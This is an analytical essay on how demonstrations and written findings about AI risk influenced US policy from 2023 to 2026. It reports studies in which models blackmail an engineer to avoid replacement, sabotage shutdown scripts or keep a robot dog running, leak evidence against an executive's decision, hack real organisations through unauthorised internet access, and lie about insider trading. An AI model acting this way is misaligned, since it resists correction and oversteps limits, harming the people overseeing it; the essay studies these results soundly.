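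If the test tubes influenced any part of the order, it was probably this one, though they did not give officials the idea. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the health department had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and that experts had been recommending mandatory screening for nearly two decades. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already in the policy stream long before chatbots could answer questions about viruses.

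The briefing could still help explain why the proposal ended up in an order about AI, which CSET thought might surprise readers. The timing fits, since Casagrande visited several months before the signing. But officials who never saw the box of test tubes could have learned much the same thing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the research to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The companies' commitments that month also included testing for biological risks. The public record doesn't show whether the box had any effect beyond that of the findings it illustrated.

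### Labels on AI-generated content

The link between a demonstration and a provision is clearest here. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of fake images and audio led Biden to prioritise labelling and watermarking, which hides a signal in a file to show that a machine produced it. He also wanted to protect older people from phone calls in which a scammer imitates a relative's voice.

In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), President Biden recalled watching a fake of himself and wondering, "When the hell did I say that?" He explained how criminals use cloned voices to get money from families, then went straight on to the order's labelling provision. Biden himself thus linked a specific display to a specific remedy, though this doesn't prove that one led to the other.

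Concern about deepfakes predated the display, though. Harris said at the same ceremony that the administration's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had been meant to address them, among other threats. The pause letter had asked for watermarking, and in July the companies had promised to develop it. Seeing the fakes probably made labelling a higher priority for Biden, but it would very likely have been one of his priorities anyway.

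The provision was also one of the order's weaker ones. It required the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling and watermarking but left labelling voluntary for companies. It did not apply to the New Hampshire robocall three months later.

### Reports on the largest models

No obvious physical demonstration prompted the executive order's strictest duties on AI companies. Developers of sufficiently powerful general models had to tell the government about the models' training, protection against theft and safety test results, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, which presidents have used in wars and during the pandemic.

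Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The smallest cluster that the order covered could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. A picture of a dog seems unlikely to have inspired such a specialized rule.

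The order does resemble part of the pause letter. Besides a pause, the letter asked for oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, and the order required companies to report both. But this resemblance is not enough to credit the letter with those requirements. Researchers had been discussing computing power as a basis for regulation for years, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate in May to license the most capable models. The order also did nothing to pause or slow AI development, although a pause was the letter's main request.

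The May statement's influence is even harder to trace because it proposed no policy. Its subject does appear in the order, which defines powerful models to include those that could evade human control through deception, or that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A deceptive AI that escapes human control is also roughly the plot of the *Mission: Impossible* film, so we can't tell from the text alone where the phrase came from.

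The film opened on July 12, after the April, May and June meetings. On July 21, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Biden may have seen the film in those nine days, but it cannot have started work that grew out of months of earlier meetings. At most it strengthened a concern he already had, which is all Reed claimed.

Biden's speech made these duties sound stronger than they were. He said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. The order required companies only to report their test results, and a company with bad results could still release its model.

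### Why Reed's story is weak evidence

Reed worked closely with the president, was in the room for the film, and had no reason to invent what Biden saw. He described what Biden saw and felt, but he did not say that any display led to a provision in the order or that the order would have been different without it.

He also gave the interview to publicise the order. A president startled by a fake of his own voice makes a better story than a memo on computing thresholds or the 2010 screening guidance, so an aide is more likely to tell that story and a reporter is more likely to print it.

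The story also grew as others repeated it. Two days after the signing, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The same article weakens that claim by noting that the order had been months in the making and that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film. In September 2024, TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) suggested that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar, who had shown Biden ChatGPT.

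Prabhakar has been more careful. When Levy asked her which issues had engaged the president most after the demonstration, she didn't name one and said the main thing to change "in that period" was his sense of urgency. That period also included the pause letter and the rapid spread of ChatGPT. She did say that the demonstration gave Biden direct experience and let her team explain how the models work. By her account in TIME, he immediately asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. If she is right, the demonstration helped mainly by prompting Biden to ask for the expert argument.

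Other influences on the order did not depend on a demonstration. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said that former president Barack Obama helped to draft the policy. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harms such as biased algorithms, and the order has a section on civil rights. Biden also thought that the government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake.

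Other governments were also acting on AI. The European Union had been working on its AI Act for more than two years, China had already issued some rules, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. The United States would probably have done something in 2023 or 2024 even if Biden had not seen demonstrations such as a fake picture of his dog. The demonstrations may have made the order come sooner or cover more, but we would need dated drafts, or memos showing what officials proposed before and after each briefing, to establish that.

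### What lasted after 2025

The screening framework came out on April 29, 2024, the first working day after the order's 180-day deadline. It covered synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. It applied only to people with federal research money, so a lone attacker who paid for their own DNA could use a supplier that did not screen, as CSET had warned.

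Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the reporting requirement for large models, because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule but not adopted it. The revocation is weak evidence of how persuasive the displays or the arguments had been, since the officials who had seen and heard them had left and Trump's team wanted to remove barriers to AI development.

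The screening framework was a separate document, so it did not disappear with the order. On May 5, 2025, Trump gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) still called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, which suggests the new administration accepted the aim. The deadline passed in early August 2025. In August 2026, a *Washington Post* investigation found that the replacement had still not appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

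Former officials blamed a lack of staff. Biden's White House had up to 30 people working on biological security by the end of his term, but at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full time. A White House official replied that Biden's policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite the larger staff, and that the Trump administration was strengthening it.

OpenAI had briefed the administration on its models' growing biological abilities in 2025 and hosted more than 50 government experts at a summit that July. The officials who heard these warnings seem to have taken them seriously, but someone still had to write the policy.

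### The 2026 letter to Congress

On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory for every supplier. Quartz (2026) reported that two Washington think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories, including executives of companies that make synthetic DNA and the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

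The letter used no physical demonstration and was fairly restrained. Its main evidence about AI was that AI systems now outscore virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. It called the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed". The full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also states that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

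The pause letter asked AI companies to stop their most valuable work, whereas the 2026 letter asked for a specific rule that would cost them almost nothing, because the duty falls on DNA suppliers. The AI executives' signatures are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The suppliers' signatures are better evidence, since the suppliers would have to do the screening. But many of them already screen voluntarily and would benefit from a law that made their competitors do the same.

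In a June 24 letter to the White House science office about DNA synthesis, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the AI executives' warning about falling barriers to biological weapons. But according to NSCEB, bipartisan legislation had already advanced in both chambers of Congress in May, the month before the executives signed their letter.

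## The blackmail test and the robot dog

Casagrande used test tubes to illustrate a chatbot's failure. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test demonstrated another AI failure without a prop. The test was set in a fictional office and produced only text, but it came up in Congress within weeks.

### An invented office

Anthropic first described the test in May 2025, in the 120-page safety report for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic found that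 it attempted blackmail 84% of the time even when the new system shared its values.

In June the company published a larger study of 16 models. In the main scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs of an adapted version. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic stressed the problem was not unique to its models.

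Anthropic also varied the scenario. The model almost never resorted to blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans. Telling it not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic reported with these results that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. It cautioned that the scenario left the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that presenting the affair alongside the replacement may have hinted that the model should use the affair to prevent its replacement. Anthropic also disclosed that it had reworked the prompt to bring out the behaviour more clearly. The 96% rate therefore comes from a situation that researchers had adjusted until blackmail was likely, so it does not measure the chance that an assistant in a real office would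 blackmail anyone.

### A story for policymakers

An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail test was meant to give the company something to describe to policymakers. The employee said the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). By that account the test was a staged demonstration, though one employee may not speak for the whole team. It was also a real experiment, since a demonstration alone would not have needed 16 models or versions in which nothing went wrong.

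The blackmail test is vivid even though there is nothing to watch. It has a victim, a secret and a threat, and its setting is familiar to anyone with a work email account. A speaker can retell it in two sentences without a screen, which is harder to do with a film or a table of scores.

Nolan (2025) covered the test for *Fortune* the day after the report came out, in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. Goldman listed other headlines in which the model "will scheme" or had "resorted to blackmail". TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) presented the larger study to a business audience as a warning to developers building AI agents.

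The story reached Congress in June 2025, when Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail test at a House hearing on competition with China. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, was among the witnesses. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi reproduces an account that called the hearing the most serious discussion of highly advanced AI that Congress had ever held. The test was only one reason. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, and Dunn also asked about a drier Anthropic paper on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before they turn harmful.

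Anthropic's own staff used the story in speeches. Daisy McGregor, its UK policy chief, told it in 2025 at the Sydney Dialogue, a technology policy conference. When a video of the speech resurfaced on social media the next year, NDTV called it a "startling new revelation", though the results were months old, and reported that Claude had threatened blackmail and planned an engineer's murder. The story was easy to retell without its caveats. The murder came from an even more artificial test, in which models could cancel an emergency call for an executive trapped in an overheating server room.

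The test's influence on law is harder to find. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing advanced AI. The bill covered systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down. That fits the behavior in the test fairly well, but researchers had reported deception by AI models since at least 2024.

Governor Newsom signed California's law on the largest AI models the same month. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The drafters clearly knew about tests like Anthropic's and decided that a staged failure should not count as an incident. Both chambers had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before the blackmail test existed, but Newsom vetoed it. The test therefore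 did not put the subject on California's agenda, though it may have helped to shape the law's definition of an incident.

### Shutdown failures with and without a body

The closest comparison between a failure on a screen and one in a robot comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In May 2025 it reported that, in text-only tests, some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script while working through basic maths problems, in some cases after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. In February 2026 it reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes kept the robot on after someone had pressed its off button.

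The text-only result was widely covered. Goldman mentioned it in *Fortune* within days, and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. After Palisade published a fuller study that September, which included models from Google and xAI, Live Science asked in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* whether AI was developing a "survival drive". Critics thought ambiguous instructions might explain the behaviour, but some models still resisted shutdown when Palisade tried clearer ones.

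The film of the robot dog seems to have received less press coverage than the blackmail test. A blog about biblical prophecy covered it in PNW's *The Moment Machines Learned To Say No* (2026), and some large news organisations may have covered it too. Editors were still interested in the subject. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a text-only study from two Californian universities, in which seven models disobeyed instructions in order to prevent the shutdown of another AI model.

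The robot dog came up in at least one legislature, when a witness described it to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The witness told the story in a few sentences, so the dog also appears in the official record only as text. Its physical form could have helped there only by making the anecdote easier to picture or by impressing the witness beforehand.

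This is a better comparison than most, because the same group showed a similar failure with and without a physical robot. There is no sign that using a robot increased the attention, but the comparison is still not fair. The dog came second, when resistance to shutdown was no longer news, and journalists give less coverage to a story they have already run. The dog also hurt and threatened nobody, whereas the blackmail test had a victim, though New York's police robot had caused controversy without one.

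A more violent example followed in September 2026, when researchers connected leading models to a robot arm. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that the models carried out dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time. That percentage appears in the summary rather than the headline, though it is far more useful to a regulator than the number of stabs, which could all come from a single run.

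The policy that best matches these failures is a "kill switch", a reliable way to turn a model off. On September 18, 2026, seven months after the robot dog demonstration, Newsom signed an executive order that calls for an assessment of whether to require one for the most advanced models, with independent checks that it works. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

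Newsom blamed the federal government for failing to oversee AI and said that AI chief executives were begging for regulation. His stated reasons did not include a robot. Pearl (2026), in *Newsom Executive Order Contains Eyebrow-Raising AI Kill Switch Proposal*, traced the public fears of that month to warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer. Both explanations point to expert argument. Real incidents had also made the idea of a kill switch more popular that summer, and an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu called for one on the grounds that models were "escaping their cages". The same article conceded that no federal bill on the dangers of these models had yet led to real accountability.

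### Demonstrations by advocacy groups

Some organisations make demonstrations specifically to educate the public and officials. CivAI, an American non-profit, builds examples of how people could misuse AI. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) describes how CivAI's co-founder Lucas Hansen privately showed a reporter in August 2025 that a current chatbot could give detailed help with creating a dangerous virus. CivAI does not release that demonstration, for fear of giving someone ideas.

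Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what the demonstration proves. CivAI estimates that AI raised the number of people capable of recreating such a virus from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025, and projects 1.5 million for 2028. Watching a chatbot answer a question cannot confirm these figures, which depend on how many people could carry out the laboratory work. Hansen acknowledged that this work would still involve many difficult steps, specialised equipment and rare materials.

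No public document seems to credit CivAI with a change in policy. A month before the demonstration, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that check their customers, but the proposal was already old. Hansen agreed with another expert in the article that governments might not take the danger seriously until someone carried out a real attack.

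Officials have watched demonstrations of this kind. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the testing company Apollo Research showed a simulated stock trader running on GPT-4 making an illegal trade on inside information and then lying about it to its manager. Governments issued a joint declaration on AI risk there, but diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand, and the prime minister had already announced a national institute to test AI models. The demonstration may have made officials more confident in decisions they had already taken.

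### Byrnes on informed optimists

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but in December 2024 he argued that demonstrations will fail to persuade many of the people who doubt this. A well-informed optimist can always examine the program and its training data and reply that of course it would behave that way in those circumstances, because every algorithm ultimately follows its code. Even people who could not have predicted the behaviour will tend to find it obvious in hindsight. An optimist who sees nothing surprising in the behaviour has no reason to worry more than before.

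Byrnes thinks demonstrations can help, but only with some people, because people dismiss the danger for different reasons. Some are wrong about how algorithms behave, some are wrong about how people or institutions will behave, and many have never considered these questions together. Showing a program misbehave can correct only the first mistake, or prompt someone in the last group to start thinking. He suggests that campaigners say whom a demonstration is for, and ideally quote real people whose predictions it disproves.

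One reader who had said such displays didn't move him agreed that this described his position fairly. He would not change his mind however many times researchers gave an AI a goal and the AI pursued it. But he named results that would change it, such as a goal-seeking agent arising by itself from a program trained only to predict text. His reply is useful because experiments could test for those results.

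Another reader thought the demonstrations were too weak. The reader argued that someone who laughs at the idea of a gun will stop laughing when a marksman shoots an apple out of their hand, and that the first nuclear test probably convinced some sceptics. Byrnes answered that this works only for doubts about what the technology can do. If an official believes that nobody would be foolish enough to switch on a lethal AI, or that the government would step in, only an event in which people actually died could prove them wrong. The two largely agreed that the open question was how many important decision-makers a demonstration would move, and at what cost.

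Someone also suggested that a demonstration would have to make particular world leaders feel personally threatened without landing its makers in prison. Biden's reaction to a fake of himself gives this some support, although he was already worried about AI. Someone else objected that a society that rewards warnings without evidence will get many false ones. This favours demonstrations, despite their limits, because they commit the person giving the warning to something others can examine.

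Byrnes's argument is about people who understand the technology. Few legislators do, and Dunn's question suggests that a simple story can get their attention. But legislators have advisers, and a well-informed adviser can give them the explanation that makes the story seem harmless.

### The charge that contrived scenarios mislead

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, called the blackmail study "irresponsible" on television in spring 2026. He said its researchers had rewritten the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. In his view, they had left blackmail as the only logical result, so the model was following instructions, not scheming. He added that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*.

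Much of this is accurate. Anthropic had disclosed that it reworked the prompt, much as a film crew might adjust the light until a car fails to detect a mannequin. The danger in practice depends on how often such situations arise. If companies ran ten million AI assistants and one in a million faced a similar dilemma, a 96% rate would mean about ten blackmail attempts. If one in a thousand did, there would be 9,600 attempts. The test measured the 96% rate but not how often such dilemmas arise, which matters much more.

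Sacks's point about instructions was weaker. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and some still did it after the researchers had told them not to. The models could also accept being replaced, and even those with the highest blackmail rates sometimes did. The prompt was developed on Claude, so the high rates in other companies' models are hard to attribute to 200 attempts to trick one system.

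One result counts against the related suspicion that the models recognised a test and played along. Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. One would expect the opposite pattern if it had been playing along, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

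The charge applies better to some later tests. In July 2026 Anthropic published a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5, working for a fictional version of Anthropic, found that a new model had apparently failed a safety test. A simulated Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, decided to release it anyway. Claude replied that it respected the decision, then passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. Its instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard", so critics could fairly say it was following them.

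Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told reporters that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to call AI dangerous because it presents itself as the company best placed to handle the danger. Aengus Lynch, who led this study and the earlier blackmail research, replied that the result was still "clearly an example of AI out of control", because nobody had told Claude to leak anything and it was unclear who would be accountable. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which reported both views in *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), also noted that Anthropic's 14,000-word post never identified Amodei as the person Claude had overruled. His name appeared only in the transcripts, which suggests that Anthropic was not mainly seeking headlines.

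Companies also have an incentive to withhold alarming results. Goldman wrote that after the first blackmail report, people on social media attacked Anthropic over its model's behaviour in tests and said the results made them distrust the model and the company. She worried that other developers would respond by publishing less. If critics treat every alarming result as a publicity stunt, companies have less reason to look for such results and even less reason to disclose them.

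The best answer to the charge is to use contrived tests to find out what can go wrong, as engineers do with crash tests, and other evidence to judge how often it does. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the internet on three occasions and hacked three real organisations. None of these cases involved blackmail, so they do not contradict what Sacks said about it, but they make it harder to argue that models misbehave only in fictional workplaces. Nobody had staged or filmed the incidents, yet members of the House responded to the written disclosure with a letter to the company, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, demanding hearings, a full investigation and federal rules.

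## Written findings on hacking and cryptography in 2026

Anthropic's July disclosure described attacks that had already happened, but in April 2026 the company had warned officials about possible future attacks because its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Eight weeks after that warning, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In December, findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, led to an urgent government warning. There is little sign that the officials behind these decisions had seen a system fail, so these are the strongest candidates for policy changes made without a vivid demonstration.

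### How officials learned about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to around 40 organisations, most of which used the model to look for flaws in their own systems. It also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A company official told Defense One (2026) that involving the government early "was a priority from the start".

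Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell convened finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* On April 17, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The best account of a change of mind is the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on Vice President JD Vance, who in February 2025 had warned against overregulating AI. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reported that a White House briefing helped alarm him. On an April call with the heads of the largest AI companies, he said models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The call prompted the administration's response, according to the *Journal*, which did not report whether anyone demonstrated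 the model at the briefing.

Some agencies could also check the claims themselves. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing Mythos by late April. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, was using it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes how the NSA first used it on its own systems. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting it in court. NSA analysts therefore had reason to doubt the company's claims, but they could check them by using the model.

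The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that on April 22 researchers from the Department of Homeland Security let House members try "jailbroken" AI models, which no longer refuse dangerous requests. In May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the committee. An aide told GovExec (2026) that the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the best models. CyberScoop reported that afterwards a subcommittee chairman planned a hearing and Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

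The May demonstration cannot have prompted the executive order. White House officials had already briefed companies on early plans for it in late April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The April display is harder to rule out on timing alone, but it was shown to the House, which did not write the order.

### The order that Trump cancelled and the one he signed

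The White House first considered giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models. In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future AI might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", referring to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Other officials, including Wiles, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

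The version that Trump was due to sign on May 21 was much milder. Companies could choose to give security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, who had recently criticised the blackmail test, had phoned Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that he argued a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead.

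Others were pressing Trump to act. Bessent wanted him to sign the order, and a few days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing. According to CyberWire's podcast *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026), cabinet secretaries and Sacks then met and agreed on a compromise. Trump signed the order on June 2. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) called it narrower than the May version, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked the day after the cancelled ceremony. The clearest difference is that the testing period fell from 90 days to 30.

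The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places most of the duties on the government. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share the work of finding, confirming and fixing software flaws. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

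The order binds agencies but places no new duties on developers, including the companies whose models caused the concern. Developers may ask whether a model is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Just Security points out that some reporters mistakenly described this as a review before public release, when the partners could have the model to themselves indefinitely before the public gets it. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

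The order also covers only hacking. The newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, noted that biological risks were conspicuously absent, although OpenAI had briefed the same administration on them in 2025. Neither the hacking warning nor the biological one depended on a physical demonstration. One difference is that officials could check the hacking warning more easily. An agency can run a model on its own network and see whether the flaws it reports are real, whereas testing whether a chatbot would help someone build a pathogen takes a laboratory study that can cost millions of dollars.

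### How much of the order was due to Mythos

The timing fits, and people close to the subject credit the model. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a conversation in which someone said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The order never mentions Mythos, but Vance's call and Bessent's meetings are better evidence than a mention would be, because they show officials reacting before they had a policy to justify.

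Some of the policy already existed. Earlier in 2026, CAISI had signed agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the order as largely an extension of that arrangement. The findings probably explain why the White House wanted a formal order that spring, but they don't explain its final terms. Officials knew about Mythos's abilities both when Trump cancelled the ceremony and when he signed the order twelve days later, but the level of agreement among his advisers had changed by then.

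On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a harsher measure, restricting access to Mythos and to Fable, a public version with extra safeguards. Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way around those safeguards. According to an article on the website of Rep. Liccardo's office, Anthropic said this warning appeared to have triggered the restriction, but disputed how serious the problem was. If Anthropic was right about the trigger, the government imposed a compulsory measure in response to a private technical warning, after months of public debate had produced a voluntary one.

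The department acted quickly, but outsiders could not judge the original danger. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, when the department partly restored access on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" on risks that he did not specify. Outsiders therefore could not judge the improvement either. A public crash test at least gives critics evidence they can dispute.

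### The cryptography findings

Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its researchers had used Mythos to find better attacks on some cryptographic methods, but that none of the results affected systems in use. More serious findings stayed private. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken modern encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

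The matter became public over nine days. Several of the events concern "post-quantum" encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand future quantum computers.

- November 30: Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers say it isn't practical.
- December 2: The NSA tells operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Eight large technology companies support the call. Officials add that there is no "immediate and widespread threat".
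- December 5: Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement.
- December 8: The NSA says it is not slowing AI.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) covers the agency's response to press reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on breaking encryption. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and build on it.

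In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

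The companies did not mention a request to pause, announce a pause, or identify the affected systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses only reduce some systems' security or defeat it completely. The companies' statement therefore neither confirms nor refutes the reports. Restricting access and limiting what the models will do could still achieve part of what a pause would, because fewer people could continue the research.

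The findings clearly sped up an existing policy. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA already had a timetable for the change, with a deadline on January 1. The agency's December notice was non-binding advice. The findings also led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

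The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser published an argument against slowing such research, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography. Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, since defenders need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

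Whether she is right depends partly on what defenders would do without a warning. Suppose they need 12 months to replace a weak system, and a hostile government would find the weakness on its own in 18 months. If an American laboratory finds it now and keeps the details safe, defenders finish six months before the hostile government would find it. If a spy steals the details after three months, the system is exposed for nine months. If the laboratory never looks and defenders start only when the hostile government succeeds, the system is exposed for at least 12 months, so research is the better choice in this example even with the theft.

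The result changes if defenders were going to replace the system within 18 months anyway, because the laboratory that never looks then leaves no exposure, while the stolen finding still leaves nine months. The move to post-quantum encryption was under way before the findings, but many organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were years from completing it. This delay favours Goldwasser's position on the original research. It is weaker support for continuing at full speed after the government's warning, because defenders already have a reason to hurry.

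### Why these findings needed no pictures

The first readers of these findings were specialists at the NSA, which VandeHei describes as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. Its analysts could understand a written result that would mean nothing to most legislators. The NSA is also responsible for protecting national security systems, so it would have been answerable for the consequences of ignoring the danger. The demonstration with a child-sized dummy in the road was not guaranteed an audience with that expertise or responsibility.

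The evidence on software flaws was also easy to check. According to Anthropic figures reported by mattsbiodefense, by late May Mythos had flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects in a month, and about nine in ten were genuine. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 271 reports and had released 75 fixes, each of which provides a little confirmation from outside Anthropic.

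Cryptographic results vary more in how easily non-experts can check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that when an attack works completely and runs within hours, its discoverers can hand over the program and let anyone try it. Smaller improvements need expert judgement, even with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to confirm that the proof is about the right claim. A specialist agency could check this in private, but most members of Congress would have to trust someone else's assessment.

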